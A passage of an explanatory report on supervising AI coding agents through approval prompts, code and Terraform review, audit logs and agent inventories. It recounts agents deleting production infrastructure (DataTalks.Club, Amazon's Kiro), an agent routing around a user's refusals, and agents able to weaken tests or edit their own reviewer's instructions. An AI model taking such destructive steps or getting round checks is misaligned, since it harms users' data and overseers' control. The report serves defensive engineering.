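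People disagree about deletion because it can be trivial or disastrous. Interviewees considered both the kind of action and whether they could undo it, and one relied on backups and git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that a prompt show whether the user can reverse the action and how.

They also warn against having a harness learn preferences from repeated approvals, since a user may have approved requests only because she was tired or had a deadline. Refusals are ambiguous too. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether this respected his refusal, and the prompt had given him no way to specify whether he was forbidding one command or the whole approach.

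Letting people decide in advance doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review them, and a third wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

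The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision instead of allowing or forbidding the action. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked.

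In this study, people who approved every action did slightly better than the automated review, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the number and kind of decisions may help explain the opposite results. Yan's participants faced 18 decisions about everyday consequences, such as sending a message, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a long series of technical commands. People may be reasonable reviewers when they have only a few decisions to make and understand them.

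*DelegationBench* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first. The agents that asked may have been more cautious to begin with, so this doesn't show that forcing an agent to ask would have the same effect.

### Which decisions need a person

A person's attention is most useful for decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and dependent on something the agent or classifier can't know. Ana's company might divide the decisions in her staging repair like this:

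| Decision | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a log or edit code on a branch | The token and sandbox | These actions are frequent, and git can undo the edits |
| Run tests or restart a staging service | The classifier | A mistake costs a few minutes |
| Rebuild the staging database instead of correcting one setting | Ana, when she approves the plan | One answer settles dozens of later actions |
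| Use a credential that the task did not come with | Ana | It may give the agent access that nobody intended |
| Send data outside the company | Ana, who runs the command herself | Nobody can call the data back |
| Change the agent's own permissions | An administrator | The change weakens every later check |
| Delete a production database | Nobody during this task | The task gives no reason to do it |

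*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed platform where agents run scientific workflows. An agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but it must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for ordinary commands. The platform has not allowed agents to do any class of action entirely on their own.

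The few prompts that remain should contain what the person needs to know. If the agent wants to delete a database as part of an approved rebuild, the harness could show:

```
Delete database "orders-staging" (db-4821)?

Environment:   staging
Last write:    3 minutes ago, by user "marta"
Can be undone: yes, for 48 hours
Your request:  "Fix the failing staging deployment"

[Delete]  [Keep this database]  [No deletions in this task]
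```

The platform has to supply these facts, because an agent that has misidentified a database will describe it wrongly. In this case, Ana can see from the last write that a colleague is still using the database. The agent had no reason to check for this, and a classifier that receives no tool results couldn't detect it. The two refusal options let her forbid either this deletion alone or the whole approach.

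Even with a good prompt, there needs to be a way to recover from a wrongly approved command, because people in Anthropic's study blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. A company can test its own staff the same way, by occasionally showing them a prompt for a dangerous command that will never run. If most people approve it, the company should reduce the number of prompts or take the decision away from the person at the keyboard.

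## Reviewing agents' changes to code and infrastructure

A reviewer sees a finished change before it takes effect and can judge all of it at once, whereas an approval prompt covers only one command before it runs. If Ana's agent edits four files, each edit may look harmless, and only someone who reads them together will notice that the staging application can now email real customers.

Review only works where a platform separates making a change from putting it into effect. Code has long had this separation, since an edit on a branch doesn't affect the live service until someone merges and deploys it. The PocketOS agent's `volumeDelete` request had no stage at which someone could review it before it took effect. Infrastructure can have this separation too if a company describes its servers and databases in files.

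### From task to merge with GitHub's coding agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on GitHub's servers and submits its code as a pull request. Suppose Ana assigns it an issue that describes a fault in the staging deployment. According to GitHub's documentation from the second half of 2026, the change goes through these steps:

1. Copilot accepts the task because Ana has write access to the repository. GitHub never shows it comments from people without that access, which closes one route for prompt injection.
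2. It edits the code in a temporary environment of its own, where it can also run GitHub users' automated tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes).
3. It pushes its work to a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. It cannot write to any other branch or run `git push` itself.
4. GitHub scans the code for security faults and leaked secrets, checks new dependencies for known vulnerabilities, and gets a second opinion from Copilot code review, a separate product. The agent tries to fix whatever they find.
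5. The agent opens a draft pull request. It cannot mark the draft as ready, approve it or merge it.
6. A person reviews the change and merges it. If the repository requires approvals, Ana's own approval doesn't count, as GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains, so a colleague has to approve it.

Under the last rule, Ana counts as an author because she requested the work. Without this rule, she could have the agent write a change and then approve it herself. But the rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, where she could merge the change after a glance.

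Unlike the tests in the agent's temporary environment, the repository's own automated tests by default wait until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". These tests run as GitHub Actions workflows, which are scripts stored in the repository, and may have access to passwords or deployment tokens. Approval is required because an agent could edit a workflow so that it prints a secret, or change the code that the workflow runs. The person approving should first review the changes, especially those in the `.github/workflows/` folder.

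Waiting for approval slows the agent down, because it doesn't learn whether those tests pass until the workflows run. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes the wait. GitHub warns that this may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. The setting is reasonable if the workflows only run tests and have no access to secrets, but a repository whose workflows can deploy to production should keep requiring approval.

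### Infrastructure as code

With infrastructure as code, a team describes its servers, networks and databases in text files, and a program makes the cloud account match them. Terraform, a widely used example, relies on a stored record called the state, which links entries in the files to real resources.

The command `terraform plan` compares the files with the state and the cloud account, then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state.

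A reviewer has to read the plan as well as the edited file, because a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose an agent has to improve security and changes one line in the description of a production database on Amazon Web Services (AWS):

```
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   engine              = "postgres"
-  storage_encrypted   = false
+  storage_encrypted   = true
   skip_final_snapshot = true
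 }
```

This looks like an obvious improvement. In shortened form, the plan reads:

```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS cannot encrypt the storage of an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one with encryption turned on. The `-/+` sign, the phrase "forces replacement" and the count of one resource to destroy all indicate this. In a plan with forty other changes, a tired reviewer could easily miss them.

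The most dangerous setting, `skip_final_snapshot = true`, stops AWS from saving a last copy before it deletes the database. It doesn't appear in the plan because Terraform hides most settings that aren't changing, so the reviewer has to find it in the file. She should reject the change and ask the team to migrate instead, by making an encrypted copy of a snapshot, restoring a new database from it and then switching the application over.

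A team shouldn't rely on a person to spot this every time. Terraform can export a plan in machine-readable form, so an automated check can reject any plan that deletes or replaces a database. The team can also add `prevent_destroy` to the database's configuration entry, which makes Terraform refuse such a plan. An agent could remove that line or the whole entry in the same pull request, so the team should also turn on AWS's deletion protection and make sure the agent's token can't turn it off.

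The changes applied need to match the ones the reviewer read. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply exactly that plan, and it rejects the plan if the state has changed in the meantime. If someone runs `terraform apply` without the saved plan after the review, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the reviewed one. The agent can prepare the files, while a separate deployment job with its own credentials applies the approved plan.

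Even planning carries some risk, because Terraform files can make Terraform run other programs during the plan. A job that plans an agent's unreviewed changes should have read-only credentials and no access to production secrets.

### The loss of the DataTalks.Club infrastructure

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production infrastructure of the course platform run by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning data skills. The infrastructure included a database that held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

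Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He then let the agent run `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` instead of reviewing the plan himself.

He noticed that Terraform was creating a long list of resources that already existed. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform ran as if no infrastructure existed yet. He cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

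Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent where it was, so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

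The agent then wrote that it would use `terraform destroy` because deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop the agent. The command deleted the database, the network, the application servers and the load balancers.

Grigorev had therefore approved the removal of duplicates and let the agent change its method, but he never describes approving a list of what the command would delete. Terraform normally shows such a list and waits for the user to type "yes". His timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation step.

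The agent's argument would have been correct with the earlier state file, which covered only the duplicates. The command was the same either way, so an approval prompt showing only `terraform destroy` would have been little help to him. A list of the resources to be destroyed would have included the database.

The automated backups had disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and he used it to rebuild the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Like Crane at PocketOS, he got his data back because the hosting company had a copy he didn't know about.

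Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He has since moved the state to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs every destructive action himself. This is sensible for a small project, but he was also watching on the night of the deletion, and he could still misread a plan. If he does, the separate backups and the nightly restore will protect him. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. If the two websites had been in separate AWS accounts,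 with a token for only the new one, `terraform destroy` could not have reached the course platform, whatever the state file contained.

### How much people can review

Grigorev had one plan to read, but a company whose developers all use agents may have thousands of changes to review each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

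The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The main estimate by He et al., which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

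Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these silent approvals each month as before, while writing comments on no more pull requests, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading. The company avoided a growing backlog mostly by letting changes bypass human review. Pull requests that received a written comment still took longer than before, with the slowest tenth taking at least 73 hours in 2026,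 up from 63.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is a little generous because the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality when the review that decides what gets merged has become more lenient.

The revert rate is more informative. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share would probably have risen if the company had suddenly begun to merge a lot of broken code. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the following week, the same author was more likely to fix a bug, but also more likely to add a new feature, by nearly the same amount. These developers seem to have been doing more work in general rather than repairing mistakes.

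A flat revert rate doesn't show that the code is as good as before, for several reasons:

- It measures a share. The number of reverts per developer still rose about 1.4 times, so more bad changes got through in absolute terms.
- Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code.
- Teams often fix a fault with a new change, particularly when later work depends on the faulty one.
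- Code can work correctly and still be hard to maintain, which may take years to matter.
- A single revert counts the same whether the fault was a misplaced button or a lost database.

He and colleagues also point out that the company was unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories. But review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally decreased as signs of AI use increased. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be due to a few prolific people whose work gets little review.

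### When both approvers are agents

Many companies require at least two people to agree to a change, usually its author and a reviewer. A bad change gets through only if both people miss the problem or both are dishonest. This protection depends on one person's failure not making the other's more likely.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that traditional security measures may not be enough once agents can act against the systems they work in. (The paper discloses that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services.) Two-party approval, for example, offers less protection when both approvers make the same mistakes. Suppose each approver misses 20% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they are two copies of the same model with identical blind spots, both will miss the same 20%, even though the record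 shows two approvals.

Two agents can also fail together because a hostile comment in the code misleads both of them, or because one person controls the instructions for both and so effectively has two votes.

GitHub's rule against approving one's own request avoids the last problem by applying to the person who directs the agent. However, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a feature from September that lets administrators count Copilot's approvals towards the required number. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval.

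GitHub (2026) had announced a few days earlier that Copilot code review would give full reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub's documentation on code review doesn't state whether Copilot's approval can count as a required approval on those pull requests. If it can, Ana could request a change that no colleague reads. A team can check this in a test repository before turning the feature on elsewhere.

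GitHub has Copilot read its review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test changes to them. An agent that edits AGENTS.md in its pull request may therefore be editing its own reviewer's instructions. Copilot also doesn't review some kinds of files, including `package.json`, which lists a project's dependencies. Administrators should exclude both the instruction files and the files Copilot doesn't review from the paths it may approve.

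A company can preserve two-party approval by counting responsible people instead of accounts. Ana and all the agents she controls then count as one party. A reviewing agent can still comment on a change or block it, but the second approval has to come from another person.

### A second model or a sort by risk

With twice as many changes per reviewer, a company can't require careful human review of everything. It can have a second model review the changes, or sort them by risk and have people review only the dangerous ones.

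GitHub has published figures for the first option, in a November post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). Copilot code review now runs several AI reviewers on each pull request and combines their findings:

| Level | Reviewers | Real issues found | Findings that were real | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | 57% | 69% | $0.19 | 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | 61% | 75% | $1.18 | 4 minutes |
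| Max | 8 | 67% | 73% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

The results are useful for the price, and few engineers could read a large change in four minutes. But even the most expensive level misses a third of the issues. The true share missed is probably higher, because GitHub can only count issues that another agent or person found.

The post also shows why adding more reviewers has limited value. If each reviewer independently has probability *p* of finding a bug, at least one of *n* reviewers will find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* = 0.6, three reviewers would find 94% of bugs and eight would find more than 99.9%. GitHub's eight reviewers find 67%. The 0.6 is only an example, and part of the shortfall comes from discarding doubtful findings, but models also miss the same kinds of bugs. In GitHub's tests at a cost of $3 per pull request, mixing models from two companies raised the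 share of critical bugs found from 61.3% to 66.2%.

Sorting changes by risk makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose a company has 100 changes a week, 10 of which could cause serious harm, and its engineers have time to review 21 properly. If they choose at random, they will review about two of the dangerous ones on average. If a rule identifies all 10, they can review every one and still have time for 11 others.

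The hard part is writing the rule. The number of changed lines is a poor guide, as the database encryption example shows. File paths are better, and plans for infrastructure are better still because they list the consequences. A company might begin with these categories:

| Change | Review before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Documentation, or new tests that leave the old ones alone | A second model |
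| Ordinary application code that the team can easily revert | A second model, then one person other than the requester |
| Workflows, dependencies, access rules or instructions for agents | One person who knows that part of the system |
| A plan that deletes or replaces anything holding data | Two people, one of whom starts the apply |

Changes to existing tests belong in the second category, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. Ordinary software should sort the changes, using rules that the pull request can't alter. If a model sorts them, the same misunderstanding that led to a bad change may also lead it to rate that change as low risk.

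The rule will still class some dangerous changes as low-risk. The engineers in the example should spend some of their 11 spare reviews on a random sample of low-risk changes to see how often the rule is wrong. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can go without human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

A company can use more than one review method. Model review is cheap enough to run on every change, but a model's approval shouldn't move a change into a lower risk category.

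### Records, rollback and revocation

When a bad change gets through, the company needs to find out what the agent did, undo it and stop it from happening again. For each action, a useful record names the person, the agent, the instruction, the tool call, the result and any approval. When Ana's agent corrects the staging password, the entry might be:

```
time         2026-11-12 14:06:31
person       ana
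agent        repair-agent, run 7f2c
instruction  "Fix the failing staging deployment" (issue 311)
tool call    update_setting(environment="staging",
                            name="DB_PASSWORD")
result       succeeded; version 18 replaced version 17
approval     ana, 14:06:12, for this call only
token        grant 52, expires 14:16
```

The instruction shows whether the agent stayed within its task, and the approval shows what Ana agreed to. The run number distinguishes this agent from other copies doing different work. The entry names the password setting but omits its value, because a log containing secrets would be a target for attackers. The log should also include refused calls, because a series of refusals may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around a limit.

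If the change is wrong, Ana should revoke the agent's access before undoing anything, or the agent may make the same change again. The entry lists the permission to revoke as grant 52. She can also search for that grant to find everything else the agent did with it, including the work of any agents it started.

She can then list the changes from run 7f2c and undo them, starting with the latest. The result field gives the version to restore and helps her avoid overwriting a colleague's work. If the setting is now at version 19, someone has changed it since, and restoring version 17 would remove that change too.

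Undoing a change to a file doesn't always undo its effects. If the team had applied the encryption change to the orders database, reverting that line would make Terraform replace the database a second time, and the data would still be missing. For changes like this, the record should include the location of a backup made just before the apply.

GitHub keeps much of this record for its own agent. Copilot is the author of each commit, the person who requested the work is the co-author, and the commit message links to a log of the session. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) reports that since April each commit has also carried a signature confirming that it came from the agent and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't indicate whether anyone reviewed the code.

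GitHub and the cloud provider keep separate records of a change. If a deployment job applies the merged Terraform files, AWS may log only the job's account. The company can connect the two records by having the job attach the commit and run number to each deployment. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a deleted database in the AWS log has to compare timestamps to work out which pull request was responsible.

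The harness and the platform should write the record to an account that the agent cannot access, so that the agent cannot edit it. In Grigorev's case, a complete record would have shown the agent replacing the state file shortly before it ran `terraform destroy`, so he would not have had to reconstruct the cause afterwards. The record would have prevented the deletion only if a program had been checking for that change.

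## Unmanaged agent activity in organisations

The audit record of Ana's staging repair exists because her company knew about the agent and arranged to log its actions. A company can't arrange this for an agent it doesn't know about. An unmanaged agent is one that runs in an organisation without a named owner, a recorded purpose or a review of its actions. It may do useful work for months before someone notices it, perhaps through an unexpected bill or a missing database.

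### How agents become unmanaged

Employees sometimes use agents that nobody has approved. A salesperson at Ana's company might build one that reads customers' enquiries and drafts quotes, and connect it to the customer database through her own login. She skips approval because it takes three weeks and she needs the quotes by Friday, not because she wants to break a rule. The database logs everything the agent reads as if she had read it herself.

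An approved agent can also have more access than anyone intended. Suppose a team approves an agent to restart staging services and, to save time, gives it an existing role (a named set of permissions) without reading what the role allows. The role also permits deletion, because a contractor once used it to rebuild databases.

Finally, an agent can keep running after its owner leaves. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent to tidy old test servers every night, then leaves the company. If the agent has its own service account, it goes on deleting servers after her login is closed, by rules that nobody remembers. If it uses her login, it stops on her last day, along with any work that colleagues relied on. To prevent this, a manager may leave her login open, which is worse than either outcome.

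| | Nobody approved it | It has more access than intended | Its owner has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | It sends private data to an outside service | It makes a change that its task never required | It keeps a working credential and follows outdated rules |
| Why nobody notices | Its actions appear under an employee's name | The approval looks complete | It still works |
| What would reveal it | A list of connected applications and AI bills | A comparison of its role with its task | A check of every agent when someone leaves |

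### Drift, old credentials and runaway bills

Some of the harm takes longer to appear than a deleted database. Suppose an agent finds that the shop's application can't reach its database because a firewall rule blocks the connection. It corrects the rule through the cloud provider's API, and the shop works again. But the company's Terraform files still contain the old rule. When a colleague applies an unrelated change three weeks later, Terraform restores the old rule and the shop goes offline.

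Engineers call this mismatch between a system and its recorded design "drift". The colleague's plan would have listed the firewall change, but without a record of the repair, he could easily mistake the new rule for an error. People cause drift too, though an engineer who made the repair by hand might remember it. A company can detect much of this drift by running `terraform plan` every night, when no edits are waiting, and reporting any difference. This won't find a server that the agent created outside Terraform, because Terraform compares only the resources it tracks.

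Old credentials are dangerous because a thief may find and use one years later, or another agent may come across one and use it while searching for a way past an error, as happened at PocketOS.

Unmanaged agents can run up costs quickly. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) lists a coding agent that kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was set to stop it. At that rate, a loop that began at eight on Friday evening would cost $84,000 by eight on Monday morning. Halamish and Tokarev work for the data-security company Cyera and collected their cases from public reports, so the $4,200 figure depends on the accuracy of the original complaint.

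### The Kiro incident at Amazon

The best-known case of an approved agent with too much access comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes, uses and sells, change an AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs.

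Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person's approval for such changes, but these engineers had not needed it. The employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older assistant. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

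Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming a misconfigured role. It said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions (groups of data centres), and that it had received no customer enquiries about it.

| Point | What the Financial Times reported | What Amazon said | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service affected | A tool for exploring AWS costs, in mainland China | Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China | Agreed |
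| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Not confirmed |
| The agent's decision | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Nothing about a deletion | Reported by four unnamed sources |
| Permissions | The agent had the engineer's permissions | The engineer had broader permissions than expected | Largely agreed |
| A second AWS event | An earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" | Disputed |
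| Response | Peer review and staff training | Mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards | Agreed |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The rebuttal did deny a second event, but Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Its statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* also referred to safeguards introduced after "these events". These statements are consistent if there was a second incident that Amazon doesn't count as an AWS outage.

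The scale of the outage depends partly on how it is described. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, objected to the phrase "one of 39 regions" because, he says, Cost Explorer failed for an entire partition, a separately run part of AWS. Even so, an outage in cost reporting is less urgent than a database outage, and neither side reports lost customer data.

Amazon doesn't explain what peer review for production access involves. A colleague might review who gets access, which could have exposed the misconfigured role, or review each change, which could have stopped the deletion even with the role misconfigured. A company copying the rule should require both reviews for changes that are hard to reverse.

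### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon argues that the engineer's role was too broad, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It concludes that the user was at fault and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence".

The premise about the role is well supported, since Amazon's account and the employees' agree on the main point. But it doesn't show that the user made the error. Amazon said the permissions were broader than expected without saying who set them. If an administrator set them and the engineer didn't know, the fault lies in how the company manages access.

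A person or a script with that role could also have deleted the environment, so Amazon should narrow the role for every caller. Replacing Kiro with another agent would have left the weakness in place. Agents may still add risk, because two callers with the same permission may use it at very different rates. As an invented example, suppose engineers delete and rebuild a live environment in one repair out of 5,000, and agents do so in one out of 500. Over 1,000 repairs, the same faulty role would lead to an average of 0.2 deletions by engineers or two by agents. Nobody has published real rates for Amazon. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for comparison.

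The default setting doesn't establish whether a person decided on the deletion. The engineer may have made that decision by approving Kiro's request, perhaps without reading the prompt properly. Or the engineer may have already allowed Kiro to act without asking, in which case nobody may have considered the deletion at all. The senior employee's remark suggests the second, but Amazon hasn't said which happened.

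If Kiro chose to delete the environment, "coincidence" is the wrong word for its involvement, because Amazon offers no evidence that the environment was about to disappear anyway. Amazon's investigators would then need to find out why Kiro chose deletion as the repair. Deleting and rebuilding is an ordinary way to fix a temporary test environment, so Kiro may not have had the information that customers depended on this one. A label on the environment or a rule against deleting live ones might have prevented the mistake, even with the broad role.

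The agent's choice doesn't excuse the people who delegated the repair and set the permissions, and it doesn't prove that the model malfunctioned. Amazon's explanation is therefore incomplete, but not false. It also suits Amazon commercially, because a vendor that blames the user has less to explain to prospective customers.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had a separate run of failures in early March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. One outage lasted nearly six hours and prevented customers from completing purchases. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's claim that someone removed the reference to AI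 before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents reviewed involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS played no part. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

By Amazon's account, this was mainly a case of bad documentation, and a person carried out the agent's advice, so it is weak evidence about agents acting without supervision. It does show that an agent without permission to change anything can still contribute to an outage. An inventory limited to agents with write access would miss such agents.

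The two sides also disagree about new rules. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a wider measure that required extra approvals and documentation for changes to critical retail systems. That measure was not specific to AI, so this account and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. The peer-review rule at AWS is better established because Amazon announced it.

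### Targets for using AI

According to the Financial Times' sources, Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking adoption closely. No published evidence connects the target to the December deletion. But such a target rewards people for running agents even when there is no work for them, and someone who starts an agent only to raise a score has no real purpose to record for it.

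By spring 2026, Amazon employees could use an internal tool, MeshClaw, to build agents that sort email or trigger deployments, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running agents just to increase their token use, a habit called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon said token use didn't count in performance reviews, though one employee said managers looked at it anyway.

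Amazon then closed KiroRank, an informal leaderboard of text-token use built by employees, as Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports. In October, Amazon revised its guidance for engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the new advice as to embrace AI but recognise when it doesn't help. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that Amazon now warns against treating usage figures as targets because this can raise costs. A company that wants more people to use agents would do better to count finished work and exclude agents without an owner from the total.

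### The lost edit of a television series

In October 2026, a season of the Swedish competition show *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared shortly before its premiere on the channel TV4. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the finished season. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

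TV4 confirmed the loss but denied that an AI agent caused it. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the channel first said it knew nothing about an AI explanation. Its programme director later said that no "independently acting AI agent" was involved and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. The channel then announced that its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff was responsible, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

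These statements allow that a person may have misused an AI tool, and they resemble Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error. But the reported agent incident remains unconfirmed, because Aftonbladet's sources are unnamed and Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, found no report of what the agent was supposed to do on the server.

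Whoever or whatever deleted the season, Mastiff could not restore it from backup, and only the raw footage survived. An editing company has much the same choices as a software company. It can let an agent sort copies of the footage while keeping the finished edit on storage that the agent can't change. It should also test the backup every so often by reopening a saved edit from it. The file that records the cuts is usually far smaller than the footage, so frequent copies of it should take up little space.

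### How many organisations keep track of their agents

The most useful survey on agent inventories comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security. It surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Only 21% said their organisation kept a real-time register of its agents, and 28% said it could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in every environment. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing people's and agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

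Those figures are probably enough to show that a live register was uncommon in late 2025, but they are too rough for finer comparisons. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points around the 21%, and nothing suggests that this sample was random. Respondents also seem to have disagreed about what counts as an autonomous agent. An organisation without a real-time register may still keep a list that it updates monthly.

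A second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) covered 418 professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. They most often found these agents in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%).

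The survey found that 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents, although the press release's headline says that they "have" unknown agents. The alliance sees a contradiction between this finding and the 68% of respondents who were confident that they had a clear view of their agents. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must be in both groups. But some of them may have been confident because they had searched for unknown agents and found them.

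The figures on retired agents and excessive actions are more worrying. Only 21% had a formal process for shutting agents down. When an agent went beyond its scope, 38% required a person's approval, 11% blocked the action automatically and 24% required a log entry, which alone would not have saved PocketOS's database.

TechRound reports that a larger survey of 921 professionals, supported by Cyera, found that 13% had strong visibility into how AI systems handled sensitive data. The question covered AI systems in general, so the figure doesn't measure the share of companies that monitor their agents.

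### Cyera's count of 188 damage cases

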